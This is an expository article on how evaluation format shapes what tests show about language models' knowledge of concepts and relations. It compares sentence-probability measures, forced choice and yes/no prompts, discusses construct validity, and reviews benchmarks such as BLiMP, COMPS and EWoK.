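# How test format shapes what evaluations show about language models' knowledge of concepts and relations

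## What it means to test a model's knowledge of concepts and relations

Tests of conceptual knowledge measure what a language model has learned about categories and their properties, such as that robins are birds and have wings. Tests of relational knowledge measure what it has learned about how two concepts connect, including the direction of the connection, such as that a wing is part of a bird and not the reverse. Tests of the same knowledge often give different results, even for one model and one set of words, and much of the difference comes from the evaluation format. The format includes what the test asks, how the experimenter gets the answer from the model, and how the answer is scored.

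Take the fact that a wing is part of a bird. An experimenter can test a model on it in at least six ways:

- Feed the model "The wing is part of the bird" and, separately, "The bird is part of the wing", and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences.
- Put both sentences in one prompt, numbered, and ask which is right. This is a forced choice.
- Ask "Is the wing part of the bird?" and accept only "yes" or "no".
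- Give the words "wing" and "bird" with a list of relation labels, such as "part of", "kind of" and "opposite of", and ask which label fits.
- Ask for a list of the parts of a bird and check whether wings appear in it.
- Set the model's output aside and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the model's internal states whether one thing is part of the other.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) tried several such tests on part-whole pairs with the 2023 models Llama 2 and GPT-4 and got mixed results.

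### Concepts, relations and their logic

Four relations recur in these tests. Hypernymy connects a category to its broader category, as bird to animal, and its reverse is hyponymy. Meronymy connects a part to its whole, as wing to bird, and its reverse is holonymy. Antonymy connects opposites, such as day and night. Thematic association is a looser connection between things that play complementary roles in the same events. *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (Kacmajor, Klubička and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of doctor and nurse, who work together in surgery. It contrasts this with taxonomic relatedness, which rests on shared features, as with river and brook.

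People seem to distinguish these two kinds of relatedness, taxonomic and thematic. *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory* contrasts dog and bear, which are both animals, with dog and leash, which both belong to going for a walk. It cites neuropsychological evidence that a person's knowledge of one kind can be impaired while the other stays intact, though researchers still dispute whether the brain has separate systems for them. The distinction matters for language models because they learn from text, where thematically related words often appear together. A model could learn that "wing" and "bird" go together without learning which is part of which.

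Relations obey logical rules, so an experimenter can check whether a model knows more than which concepts go together. R(x, y) means "x stands in relation R to y".

- A relation is symmetric if R(x, y) implies R(y, x). Antonymy is symmetric: if day is the opposite of night, night is the opposite of day.
- A relation is asymmetric if R(x, y) rules out R(y, x). Hypernymy is asymmetric: every bird is an animal, so "animal" cannot also be a narrower category under "bird".
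- A relation is transitive if R(x, y) and R(y, z) together imply R(x, z). A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a robin is an animal.

Each rule can be tested by swapping the two words. The right answer should stay the same for a symmetric relation and change to the inverse for an asymmetric one. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) builds this test into its scoring. A model labels every pair in both orders and earns credit only when both labels are correct.

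Parthood is a little more complicated than the other relations. Philosophers usually treat it as antisymmetric, which is weaker than asymmetric. Two different things can't be parts of each other, but a thing may count as part of itself. This difference doesn't matter for pairs like wing and bird. Transitivity is a bigger problem. A feather is part of a wing, a wing is part of a bird, and the feather is also part of the bird. A handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, but many people hesitate to call the handle part of the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) traces most such cases to an ambiguity in the word "part". The handle is part of the house in the broad sense, but not in the narrower sense of a functional part. Proietti and Lenci left transitivity out of their experiments for reasons of this kind and tested only whether models reject the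 reversed relation. That seems right, because a model that answers "no" about the handle may not be mistaken.

Ambiguous words cause a similar problem. "Day" can mean the hours of light, with night as its opposite, or the full 24 hours, with night as one of its parts. A test with a single answer key will mark one of these readings wrong. Cao and colleagues therefore replace the words with glosses, short definitions that each pick out one sense. Some relations are close in meaning even when the senses are fixed. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* that one can call a table a kind of furniture and also a part of the furniture.

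### Probabilities and instructions

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. After training it can assign a probability to any string. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

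A single value of this sum is hard to interpret because longer sentences and rarer words lower it, whatever the sentence means. Experimenters therefore compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect. The two wing sentences make a good minimal pair because they contain the same words in a different order.

Even a clean comparison measures how likely a text is, and likely texts do not always describe likely events. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example of a person breathing and a person dying. People breathe constantly but seldom write about it, so "a person dying" is the more probable text. The same may be true of the most mundane facts about concepts, which tests often cover.

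A model with only this training is a base model. Given the question "Is the wing part of the bird?", it continues the text, perhaps with another question. Instruction tuning trains the model further to follow requests and answer questions. This makes prompting practical but complicates comparisons between models, because no wording is neutral between base and tuned models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used one sentence-completion prompt for both kinds to hold the wording constant. Its appendix acknowledges that this choice could have put the tuned models at a disadvantage, since their training had prepared them for questions, and describes a second run in which 21 tuned models received questions in their own prompt templates.

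Tuned models still compute probabilities, so in principle an experimenter can use either method on them. But Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that developers have been restricting access to the probabilities of newer models. This leaves prompting as the only option for some systems.

### Three choices inside a format

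Test format involves three independent choices, one of which is whether to prompt the model or measure the probabilities it assigns.

In an acceptability test, the model must judge a whole sentence, such as whether "The bird is part of the wing" sounds wrong. In a relation test, it must identify how two concepts, such as wing and bird, are related and in which direction. The acceptability test is coarser because a sentence can sound odd for many reasons, and the judgment does not include the reason. A model might prefer "The wing is part of the bird" simply because "part of the bird" is a more common phrase than "part of the wing".

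The experimenter must also decide whether to measure the answer by the model's probabilities or by its reply to a prompt. Either method can be used for both questions. For acceptability, one can compare the probabilities of the two sentences or ask "Does this sentence make sense?" For the relation, one can compare the probabilities of "part" and "kind" as the next word in a suitable sentence, or ask the model to name the relation. Suppose a study finds that a model does well on acceptability, measured by probability, and badly on relations, measured by prompt. Because the two tests differ in both question and method, the gap might come from the harder question or from the prompt, and one cannot tell which from the scores alone.

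The method of reading can matter a great deal on its own. Kauf and colleagues took pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" and measured whether models favoured the more plausible one. They held the sentences fixed and varied the method. These are their results for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Chance |
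|---|---|---|---|
| Compare sentence probabilities | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Forced choice between the two sentences | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes/no question about each sentence | 14% | 46% | 25% |

Whether tuning appears to have improved Mistral's grasp of plausible events depends on the test. The base model does better when measured by sentence probability, but the tuned model does better on forced choice. The successful prompt also failed with Falcon and MPT, two models of the same size. Both stayed at chance on every prompt, even though their sentence probabilities favoured the plausible version in 71% to 79% of these pairs.

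The bottom row of the table also shows the effect of scoring. Kauf and colleagues gave credit on the yes/no question only when a model was right about both sentences of a pair, so guessing would score 25%. The tuned model's 46% is therefore well above chance, though it looks worse than a coin toss. Scoring by pair gives no credit to a model that always says "yes", which would get half the questions right if each counted separately. Scoring can also understate what a model knows. If the answer key has "wing" and the model lists "wings", an exact-match rule marks the answer wrong.

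*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides benchmarks in a related way, into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems in a short free response, and the metric is exact match. "Task" here includes both the question and the form of the response. For language models it is useful to separate the two, since the same question can be tested using the model's probabilities or the text it generates.

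### Construct validity, competence and performance

Nobody can observe a model's knowledge of parts and wholes directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl set out for psychological testing in 1955, is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Two checks are central to it. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should not track some other construct instead (discriminant validity). For example, if a yes/no test and a labelling test both measure part-whole knowledge, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and neither ranking should instead reflect how well the models follow instructions.

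Some evidence suggests that models do poorly on the check for agreement across tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports an experiment that used three techniques from cognitive psychology to estimate how people and models organise concepts. The estimates for people stayed much the same across tasks. Estimates for the same model agreed less with one another, although each was fairly close to the human estimate. These were 2023 models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

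However, agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Porada explains measurement with two thermometers, each of which gives the true temperature multiplied by some weight, plus its own error. If the errors are independent, agreement between the thermometers is good evidence that both measure temperature. Two prompt-based tests are unlikely to have independent errors, because both depend on the model's ability to follow instructions, and they could agree perfectly because both measure that ability.

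Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, that is, evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required output in a structured format. Producing that format can itself be difficult for a model, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format rather than with the ability being tested.

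Linguists and psychologists approach the same problem by distinguishing competence from performance, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky (1965). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms so that they apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or fails from panic despite being competent.

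When a language model knows more than a test shows, the reason is often an auxiliary task demand, an ability that the test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned English syntax as well as any other model and still be unable to answer "Is this sentence grammatical?" *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) reports that more demanding evaluation methods gave lower scores in four domains, from analogies to grammaticality judgements. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference in knowledge between a small model and a large one.

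Task demands can also distort comparisons with people. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which humans beat language models at subject-verb agreement across nested clauses. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

### Two opposite errors

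A single pass or failure does not settle whether a model has the knowledge being tested. An evaluator can credit a model with knowledge when a shortcut would explain its success. For example, a model biased towards "yes" will agree that a wing is part of a bird, but also that a bird is part of a wing. An evaluator can also miss knowledge that the test obscures, as when a base model fails to answer "yes" or "no" but assigns the right sentence a much higher probability than the wrong one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects these errors to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into a system, and anthropodenial, primatologist Frans de Waal's term for refusing to recognise a capacity because it takes an unfamiliar form.

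Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study language models almost always use the competence/performance distinction to explain away models' successes rather than their failures. They suspect that the habit began as a reasonable reaction to hype. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) discusses critics who use the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistic theory, and considers the dismissal premature.

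Designing a test to avoid one error tends to increase the risk of the other. Asking for a relation label removes the reward for always saying "yes", but the model must also understand the labels and answer in the required form. Reading probabilities directly removes those demands but lets word frequency and common phrasing influence the results again. Evidence from inside the model can help, especially when an experimenter alters an internal representation and the answer changes with it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, such evidence is still scarce, partly because it requires access to the model's weights, and most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks.

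## Tests based on which sentence a model finds more likely

The simplest test of a language model compares the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. The test requires no instructions or reply, so it works even on base models. Researchers first used it for grammar, then extended it to the properties of concepts and to everyday knowledge about the world. Two sentences that differ only in grammar can share nearly all their words, but a true statement about a concept often contains the words that occur together most often in text, so a model may find it more likely for that reason alone.

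### The scoring rule

A model passes an item if

log P(good sentence) > log P(bad sentence)

and its accuracy is the share of items it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The difference between the two log probabilities is the margin. Accuracy ignores the margin's size, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

Longer sentences tend to lose under this rule. One remedy is to divide by the number of words:

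(1/n) log P(w₁ … wₙ)

Suppose the right sentence has eight words and a total log probability of −28, while the wrong one has five words and a total of −20. The wrong sentence has the higher total, but the right one has the higher average per word (−3.5 versus −4). The two rules can disagree only when the sentences differ in length, which is why test designers try to keep the lengths equal.

Another variant keeps the target text T fixed and changes the context C before it:

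log P(T | C₁) > log P(T | C₂)

A test can compare the probability of "can fly" after "A robin" with its probability after "A penguin". Because both sides use the same words, how common those words are doesn't affect the comparison, but how strongly they are associated with each bird's name still does. If T is "can fly" and C is the text before it, subtracting log P(T) from both log probabilities leaves the comparison unchanged. Each side becomes log P(T | C) − log P(T), the pointwise mutual information of T and C, which is a standard measure of how strongly two pieces of text go together. A strong association may reflect knowledge that robins fly, or only that "robin" and "fly" appear in the same passages.

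*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) gives the scores of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for an item about hooves. Each score is the log probability of "has hooves" after the words shown. "Fep" and "wug" are invented words.

| Text before "has hooves" | Right | Wrong | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse / A dog | −3.829 | −4.963 | +1.134 |
| A fep is a horse / dog. Therefore, a fep | −2.153 | −3.392 | +1.239 |
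| A wug is a dog. A fep is a horse. Therefore, a fep / wug | −2.919 | −2.895 | −0.024 |
| A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a fep / wug | −3.616 | −3.092 | −0.524 |

All four rows use the same fact about hooves. GPT-J passes the plain item and the one in which an invented animal inherits a horse's hooves. It fails when the text also mentions a dog, narrowly if the dog comes first and more clearly if the dog comes between the horse and the conclusion.

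### BLiMP and grammatical acceptability

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, turned the method into a standard benchmark. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, which a program generated from templates written by linguists. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The two sentences are usually the same length, and they differ in at most one vocabulary item. Some pairs describe odd events, such as running around glaciers, but both sentences are equally odd, so the oddness doesn't affect the comparison.

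GPT-2, the best model in the original BLiMP study, scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual people. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four scored 61.2%, so local word patterns alone are not enough to do well on the test.

Even so, Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating a good score as proof of human-like knowledge. Their example is sentences like "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" stands in for the missing object of "find", which linguists call a gap. Models mostly succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, but failed when it had a gap it should not have. A model that had learned the general rule should manage both, but a benchmark with only the easier kind would have made these models appear to have learned it.

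Words after the critical one can also determine whether a model passes an item. A model might prefer "The cats are numerous" because "are numerous" is a more common phrase than "is numerous", even if it doesn't find "are" more likely than "is" after "cats". Comparing probabilities only at the critical word avoids this. On BLiMP, this method and comparing whole sentences gave similar results overall, though they differed for some kinds of sentence.

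*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests how far the pair design cancels the effect of word frequency. It regenerates all 67 sets with words from controlled frequency bands, and the rarest versions contain words such as "enterprisers". As the words got rarer, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, but accuracy changed little. Seven base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families scored 75.7% to 78.6% with common words and 73.9% to 77.7% with the rarest. (The items are new, so these scores are not comparable with GPT-2's 81.5%.) Accuracy fell more where the contrast depends on a fact about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Rare words may therefore lower scores on tests of concepts too, since a concept's properties also have to be learned word by word.

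The cancelling works only if both sentences contain equally common words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a small French model that scored 34%, well below chance, on a translated supplement to BLiMP. In one set, the right sentence used "médecin" (doctor) and the wrong one used "chaise" (chair), which was more frequent in the training text. The model gave the sentence with the more frequent word a higher probability, whether or not that sentence was right.

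A benchmark's labels can be wrong too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 people. In 5.5% of the pairs, no more than half the judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable. When given forced-choice prompts, the language models tested caught only 9% to 20% of these pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%.

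Asking a model to rate each sentence separately caught more bad items, but it also flagged many good ones, which tended to be harder for models. On BLiMP and a Quebec French benchmark, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the good items that the main filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything the filter flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of items at random made no difference. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the filtering mainly distorts claims about how close models are to mastering the material.

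### COMPS and the choice of foils

COMPS applies the same idea to properties of concepts. Misra and colleagues started from a database of properties that 123 people had listed for everyday things. The lists had large gaps. People had mentioned "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so a test built on the raw lists would have penalised models for attributing breathing to the rest. The researchers therefore used a manually extended version, with 521 concepts and 3,645 properties, to build 49,280 pairs.

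They chose the foils, the wrong concepts, in four ways. For "has striped patterns", where the right concept is the zebra, the foils are:

- a horse, which is close to the zebra in a taxonomy
- a deer, which shares many of its properties
- a giraffe, which appears in similar texts
- a bat, picked at random

The choice of foil made a large difference. Of the 22 models tested, even the weakest scored 71% against random foils. Against similar foils, the best score was 76%, and accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. The three kinds of similarity were about equally hard. A random foil may require only that the model distinguish a bear from a bottle, which it can do from the words that usually appear near each, so a high score with such foils is weak evidence of what the model knows about bears. GPT-J chose correctly against all four foils for 53% of the combinations of concept and property, far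 above the 6.25% expected from guessing but well below its accuracy against random foils.

Further items test inheritance, the step from "A wug is a robin" to "a wug can fly". No training text is likely to state the conclusion, so a model can't simply have memorised it. These were the average accuracies, with chance at 50%:

| Items about animals | Average of 22 models |
|---|---|
| Plain property | 67.1% |
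| Inheritance by an invented animal | 68.9% |
| Inheritance, distractor first | 59.2% |
| Inheritance, distractor just before the conclusion | 47.2% |

Models did slightly better on the inheritance items than on the plain facts those items depend on, which is suspicious. When models failed a plain item, they still passed the matching inheritance item 41.3% of the time. They could not have inferred that a wug can fly from a fact about robins that they had got wrong. Guessing would produce passes like these, and so would an association between "robin" and "fly", since both words still appear in the inheritance item.

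The distractors make that association less useful, because the text now contains the words for both animals. With the distractor just before the conclusion, GPT-J scored 26.2 points below chance, even on items whose plain version it had passed. Guessing would give a score of 50%, so GPT-J must have been following a cue. Apparently it gave the property to whichever invented animal the text had introduced last. This would produce right answers when the distractor comes first, so the 59.2% may also overstate what GPT-J knows.

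Increasing model size did not fix this at the time. On a smaller sample, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored about 91% without a distractor and below chance with one just before the conclusion. Still, these may not be failures of conceptual knowledge, since a model could know that horses have hooves but lose track of which invented animal was the horse. Misra and colleagues also did not test people on the distractor items, so there is no human score for comparison.

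### EWoK and knowledge in context

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, wanted a test that a model could not pass by recognising familiar sentences. Each item has two contexts and two targets. In one context a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left; in the other Ali turns right. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". Each target fits one context and not the other:

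P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

A model gets half a point for each comparison it gets right. If it favours the same context for both targets, it scores 50%.

The first dataset has 4,374 items in 11 domains, including social relations and the behaviour of materials. The best of 20 open models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%, and people scored 95%. On average, the models did best on social interactions (86%) and worst on spatial relations (62%), where people scored 96%. Some of the answer key is disputable. Certain combinations of names and objects made a supposedly implausible target plausible, and people often accepted that a bakery to someone's north is to their south once they turn around.

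The two-sided design removes the advantage of a common target sentence, but model accuracy still depended on features of the wording that should not matter. Models did worse on longer items and, once the researchers accounted for domain, better on items with more common words. The researchers also built a crude baseline from word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. The baseline adds up the lists for the words in the context, does the same for the target, and measures how similar the two sums are, ignoring word order. It scored only 39%, but its successes helped predict which items language models would get right, though not which items people would. Length and word frequency affected human accuracy at most weakly.

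Even swapping the names and objects in the templates changed some models' scores by up to 7 points, compared with 2 for people. Domain still affected scores after the researchers accounted for all these features, so wording alone doesn't explain the difficulty of spatial relations.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested three ways to get the answer: comparing probabilities, asking models to rate each combination of context and target from 1 to 5, and asking them to choose which of two contexts fitted a target. Probabilities gave higher scores in nearly all cases, even though the prompts included two worked examples and the models were restricted to valid answers. In a pilot with people, ratings and choices correlated at 0.96.

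Many models gave the same reply to every prompt. Equal ratings earned half credit, which hid some of this. When the researchers required a strictly higher rating for the right combination, Llama 3 70B, the best model at the rating task, fell to 59%. MPT-7B fell to 2%, although it had done about as well as Llama when measured by probability. However, the study used one prompt for all models and left out tuned models that need their own prompt template, so better prompting might have narrowed the gap.

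### Recent scores on all three tests

BLiMP, COMPS and EWoK are now part of BabyLM, a yearly competition for models trained on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. Its smallest track allows a corpus of 10 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the track's 2025 winner on language tasks was a model whose scores appear in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025). In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list ten leading entries for 2026 as of September 8, including two of their own.

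| Test | 2025 winner | Ten entries, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 71.4% | 67.1–73.1% |
| COMPS | 54.2% | 52.1–55.4% |
| EWoK | 51.0% | 49.8–56.1% |

Ten million words seem to be enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar but not much about concepts or the world. Ten times as much text does not obviously help. The French model in *Right Tool, Right Job* trained on 100 million words and stayed at chance on EWoK, even after extra training on Wikipedia text chosen for the test. The COMPS figures are harder to interpret because the BabyLM score combines plain property items with inheritance and distractor items. An average near 50% could hide knowledge of properties if a model scores below chance on the distractor items. None of these results carry over to large models, which train on far more text.

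### Impossible and improbable events

In most plausibility tests, the right sentence describes something that is possible, typical and closely related to the words around it. A model could therefore pass on any of these grounds. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated them, using sentences from earlier experiments with people. All the English sentences in a set share a beginning, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …", and differ in the last word:

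- "doctor" is possible, typical and related to the rest of the sentence
- "patient" is possible and related, but not typical
- "guest" is possible, but neither typical nor related
- "medication" is impossible but related
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated

Each pair contains a possible sentence and an impossible one, which gives an inanimate thing a role that only a living being can fill. A model passes if it assigns the possible sentence a higher probability. The published scores cover 40 base models with up to 14 billion parameters, each tested on 154 pairs per English comparison.

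| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest and highest model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

Models tell possible from impossible almost perfectly in the comparison between doctors and stamps, but every model scores below chance when a related but impossible word is compared with an unrelated but possible one. Results were similar in Mandarin, where 25 models scored 22.4% to 50.0% on the corresponding comparison, though it had only 57 pairs. The Mandarin sentences differed in the verb, as in a student who "hung" or "baffled" a maths problem.

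Michaelov and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. They measured relatedness with a statistical method based on word use, and typicality with human plausibility ratings. Both had clear effects. A model was more likely to pass if the possible word was more related or more typical, and less likely if the impossible word was. Word frequency also had an effect, with the largest test statistics of the three factors. Michaelov and colleagues call frequency a possible confound that needs more study.

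Larger models were not reliably better. Gemma 2 9B scored 16.8% on the hardest comparison, while the older Gemma 7B scored 41.3%. The researchers also tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved throughout training. The models generally improved with training on every comparison except guests against medications, where they never rose above chance and the larger ones if anything got worse.

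The study concludes that models rely on typicality and relatedness and that their understanding of events is fragile. The table also supports a milder reading. When both words are related to the sentence ("patient" and "medication") or both are unrelated ("guest" and "stamp"), models still chose the possible event about 70% to 80% of the time. So they have probably learned something about who can discover a cure, or at least that a person usually follows "discovered by", although relatedness outweighs this when the two conflict.

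People's predictions show a similar effect. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a visit to an art museum and a wait in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". As they read, they anticipated "painting" more than "toothbrush", although neither word makes sense there and readers were equally unlikely to offer either as an ending. This doesn't mean they thought someone could wait in a painting. Similarly, a model's probabilities may show what it expects to read next without establishing what it has learned about the event.

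### Probability and relevance in conditional sentences

Acceptability is also ambiguous for sentences of the form "If A, then B". One reason to accept such a sentence is that B is probable given A, and another is that A is relevant to B. In "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", B may be probable given A, since televisions usually work, but the sentence sounds odd because socks have nothing to do with whether a TV works.

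Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, measured the two ingredients separately. They used 144 conditionals of the form "if A, then B" in 12 everyday scenarios from an earlier study of people. In each scenario A supports B, counts against B or is irrelevant to it, and how likely A and B are to begin with also varies. Four tuned models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5, rated the probability of B assuming A, the probability of the whole conditional and its acceptability, each from 0 to 100. This is a prompted test, unlike the others in this section.

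A statistical model then estimated how much each ingredient contributed to the ratings of the whole conditional. The table uses a scale one unit wide and covers prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Effect of P(B given A) | Supporting A compared with irrelevant A |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.21 | 0.30 |

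The larger Llama rated conditionals almost entirely by probability, while the larger Qwen gave more weight to relevance, or whether A supports B. Two models can therefore rate the same true conditional highly for different reasons. The balance also depends on the prompt. In the larger Llama, the effect of A supporting B rose from 0.01 to 0.19 with three worked examples, and to 0.31 when the model reasoned step by step. People were sensitive to both probability and relevance, and probability raised their ratings most when A supported B. The models combined the two less consistently, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

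Orth and colleagues also computed the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. These correlated only weakly with the probability ratings (Pearson's r between 0.07 and 0.19). Correcting for length strengthened the correlations somewhat, but they were still moderate at most. Measuring a sentence's probability and asking how probable its claim is are evidently not interchangeable.

### What a pass and a failure establish

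"The wing is part of the bird" and "The bird is part of the wing" contain the same words, so a model that had learned only that wings and birds go together would have no basis for rating one as more likely. Passing on this pair is better evidence of relational knowledge than passing on most COMPS items, where the right and wrong sentences name different concepts. A model could still pass because "part of the bird" is a familiar phrase. Experimenters can check for this by rewording the pair, for instance as "The bird has a wing" and "The wing has a bird", and by including pairs in which the wrong sentence contains the more common phrase.

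A model that passes all of these has learned something about direction, at least for wings and birds. It may still not distinguish parts from kinds, because none of the pairs contrasts the two. Testing that would require a foil such as "The wing is a kind of bird".

A failure means that whatever the model has learned about the relation did not outweigh the other influences on the sentences' probabilities. In the hooves example, GPT-J passed until one sentence about a dog was added. Scores far below chance are often more informative than scores at chance, because they point to a competing cue that the experimenter can look for and control. The evidence that a model lacks the knowledge is strongest when the sentences are matched for frequency, relatedness and typicality, and the model still does no better than chance in several wordings. Even then, another format might reveal the knowledge,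 since a tuned model such as Mistral can score higher on forced choice than on sentence probability.

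## Reading probabilities, forced choices and yes/no answers

As Mistral's results showed, the same sentences can give very different scores depending on whether an experimenter compares their probabilities, asks the model to choose between them or asks a yes/no question about each. In studies from 2023, comparing probabilities usually gave the highest scores. Larger models have since closed the gap, and forced choice now gives much higher scores on some material. Scoring accounts for part of these differences, because a yes/no answer depends on how readily a model answers "yes" as well as on what it has learned.

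### The first comparisons

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurements with prompting on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. For example, an experimenter can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The experimenter can also use a metalinguistic prompt, which asks about a piece of language. This prompt quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next, and the experimenter compares the same two probabilities after the question. A model that answered the question perfectly would produce the same probabilities both times, but models are not guaranteed to do so.

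The study had four tasks, each with three wordings of the prompt:

| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple sentences about familiar concepts and 222 news items |
| Choose between two last words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" |
| Say whether one sentence is good English (yes/no) | 735 grammatical minimal pairs |
| Say which of two sentences is better | The same 735 pairs |

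The six models were three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Measuring probabilities directly gave the best result in nearly every comparison. The prompted and direct preferences also differed on individual items. They correlated less strongly for whole sentences than for single words, and less strongly when more text separated the quoted sentence from the answer.

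The one clear exception was a small follow-up in Mandarin, where GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence about 80% of the time when prompted, but only 60% of the time by probability. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may score isolated Chinese sentences badly and benefit from the extra Chinese text in a prompt.

They conclude that failing a prompt cannot establish that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They also suggest that a model's sentence probabilities correspond to its competence and its prompted answers to its performance. This second claim is less safe than the first, because frequent words and familiar phrases distort sentence probabilities too, so the probabilities don't measure competence alone.

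The usual explanation for the gap is auxiliary task demands, such as interpreting the question and expressing the answer in the required form. Hu and Frank distinguish these demands from the difficulty of the problem itself. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the problems harder, while turning them into word problems adds a demand for reading. If these auxiliary demands cause the gap, it should shrink as models become more capable.

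Hu and Frank tested this prediction on 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompted judgments with probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared writing an answer with choosing among options. They measured most of the gaps between formats in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is larger than a rise from 50% to 55%.

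The gap shrank as models got larger for word prediction, grammar and analogies, but not reliably for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046). In two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, prompted grammar scores stayed near chance at every size, so there was no improvement to close the gap. Across ten saved versions of one OLMo model, word prediction measured directly levelled off early in training, while prompted word prediction kept improving. This would be expected if a model learns to predict words before it learns to answer questions about them.

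### Sensitivity and response bias

A model can also score low on yes/no questions for a reason that has little to do with understanding the prompt. In Hu and Levy's probability comparison, a model only had to rank the good sentence above the bad one. On the yes/no prompt, it had to give "yes" a higher probability than "no" for the good sentence and a lower probability than "no" for the bad one. A model could rank every pair correctly and still give "yes" the higher probability for both sentences.

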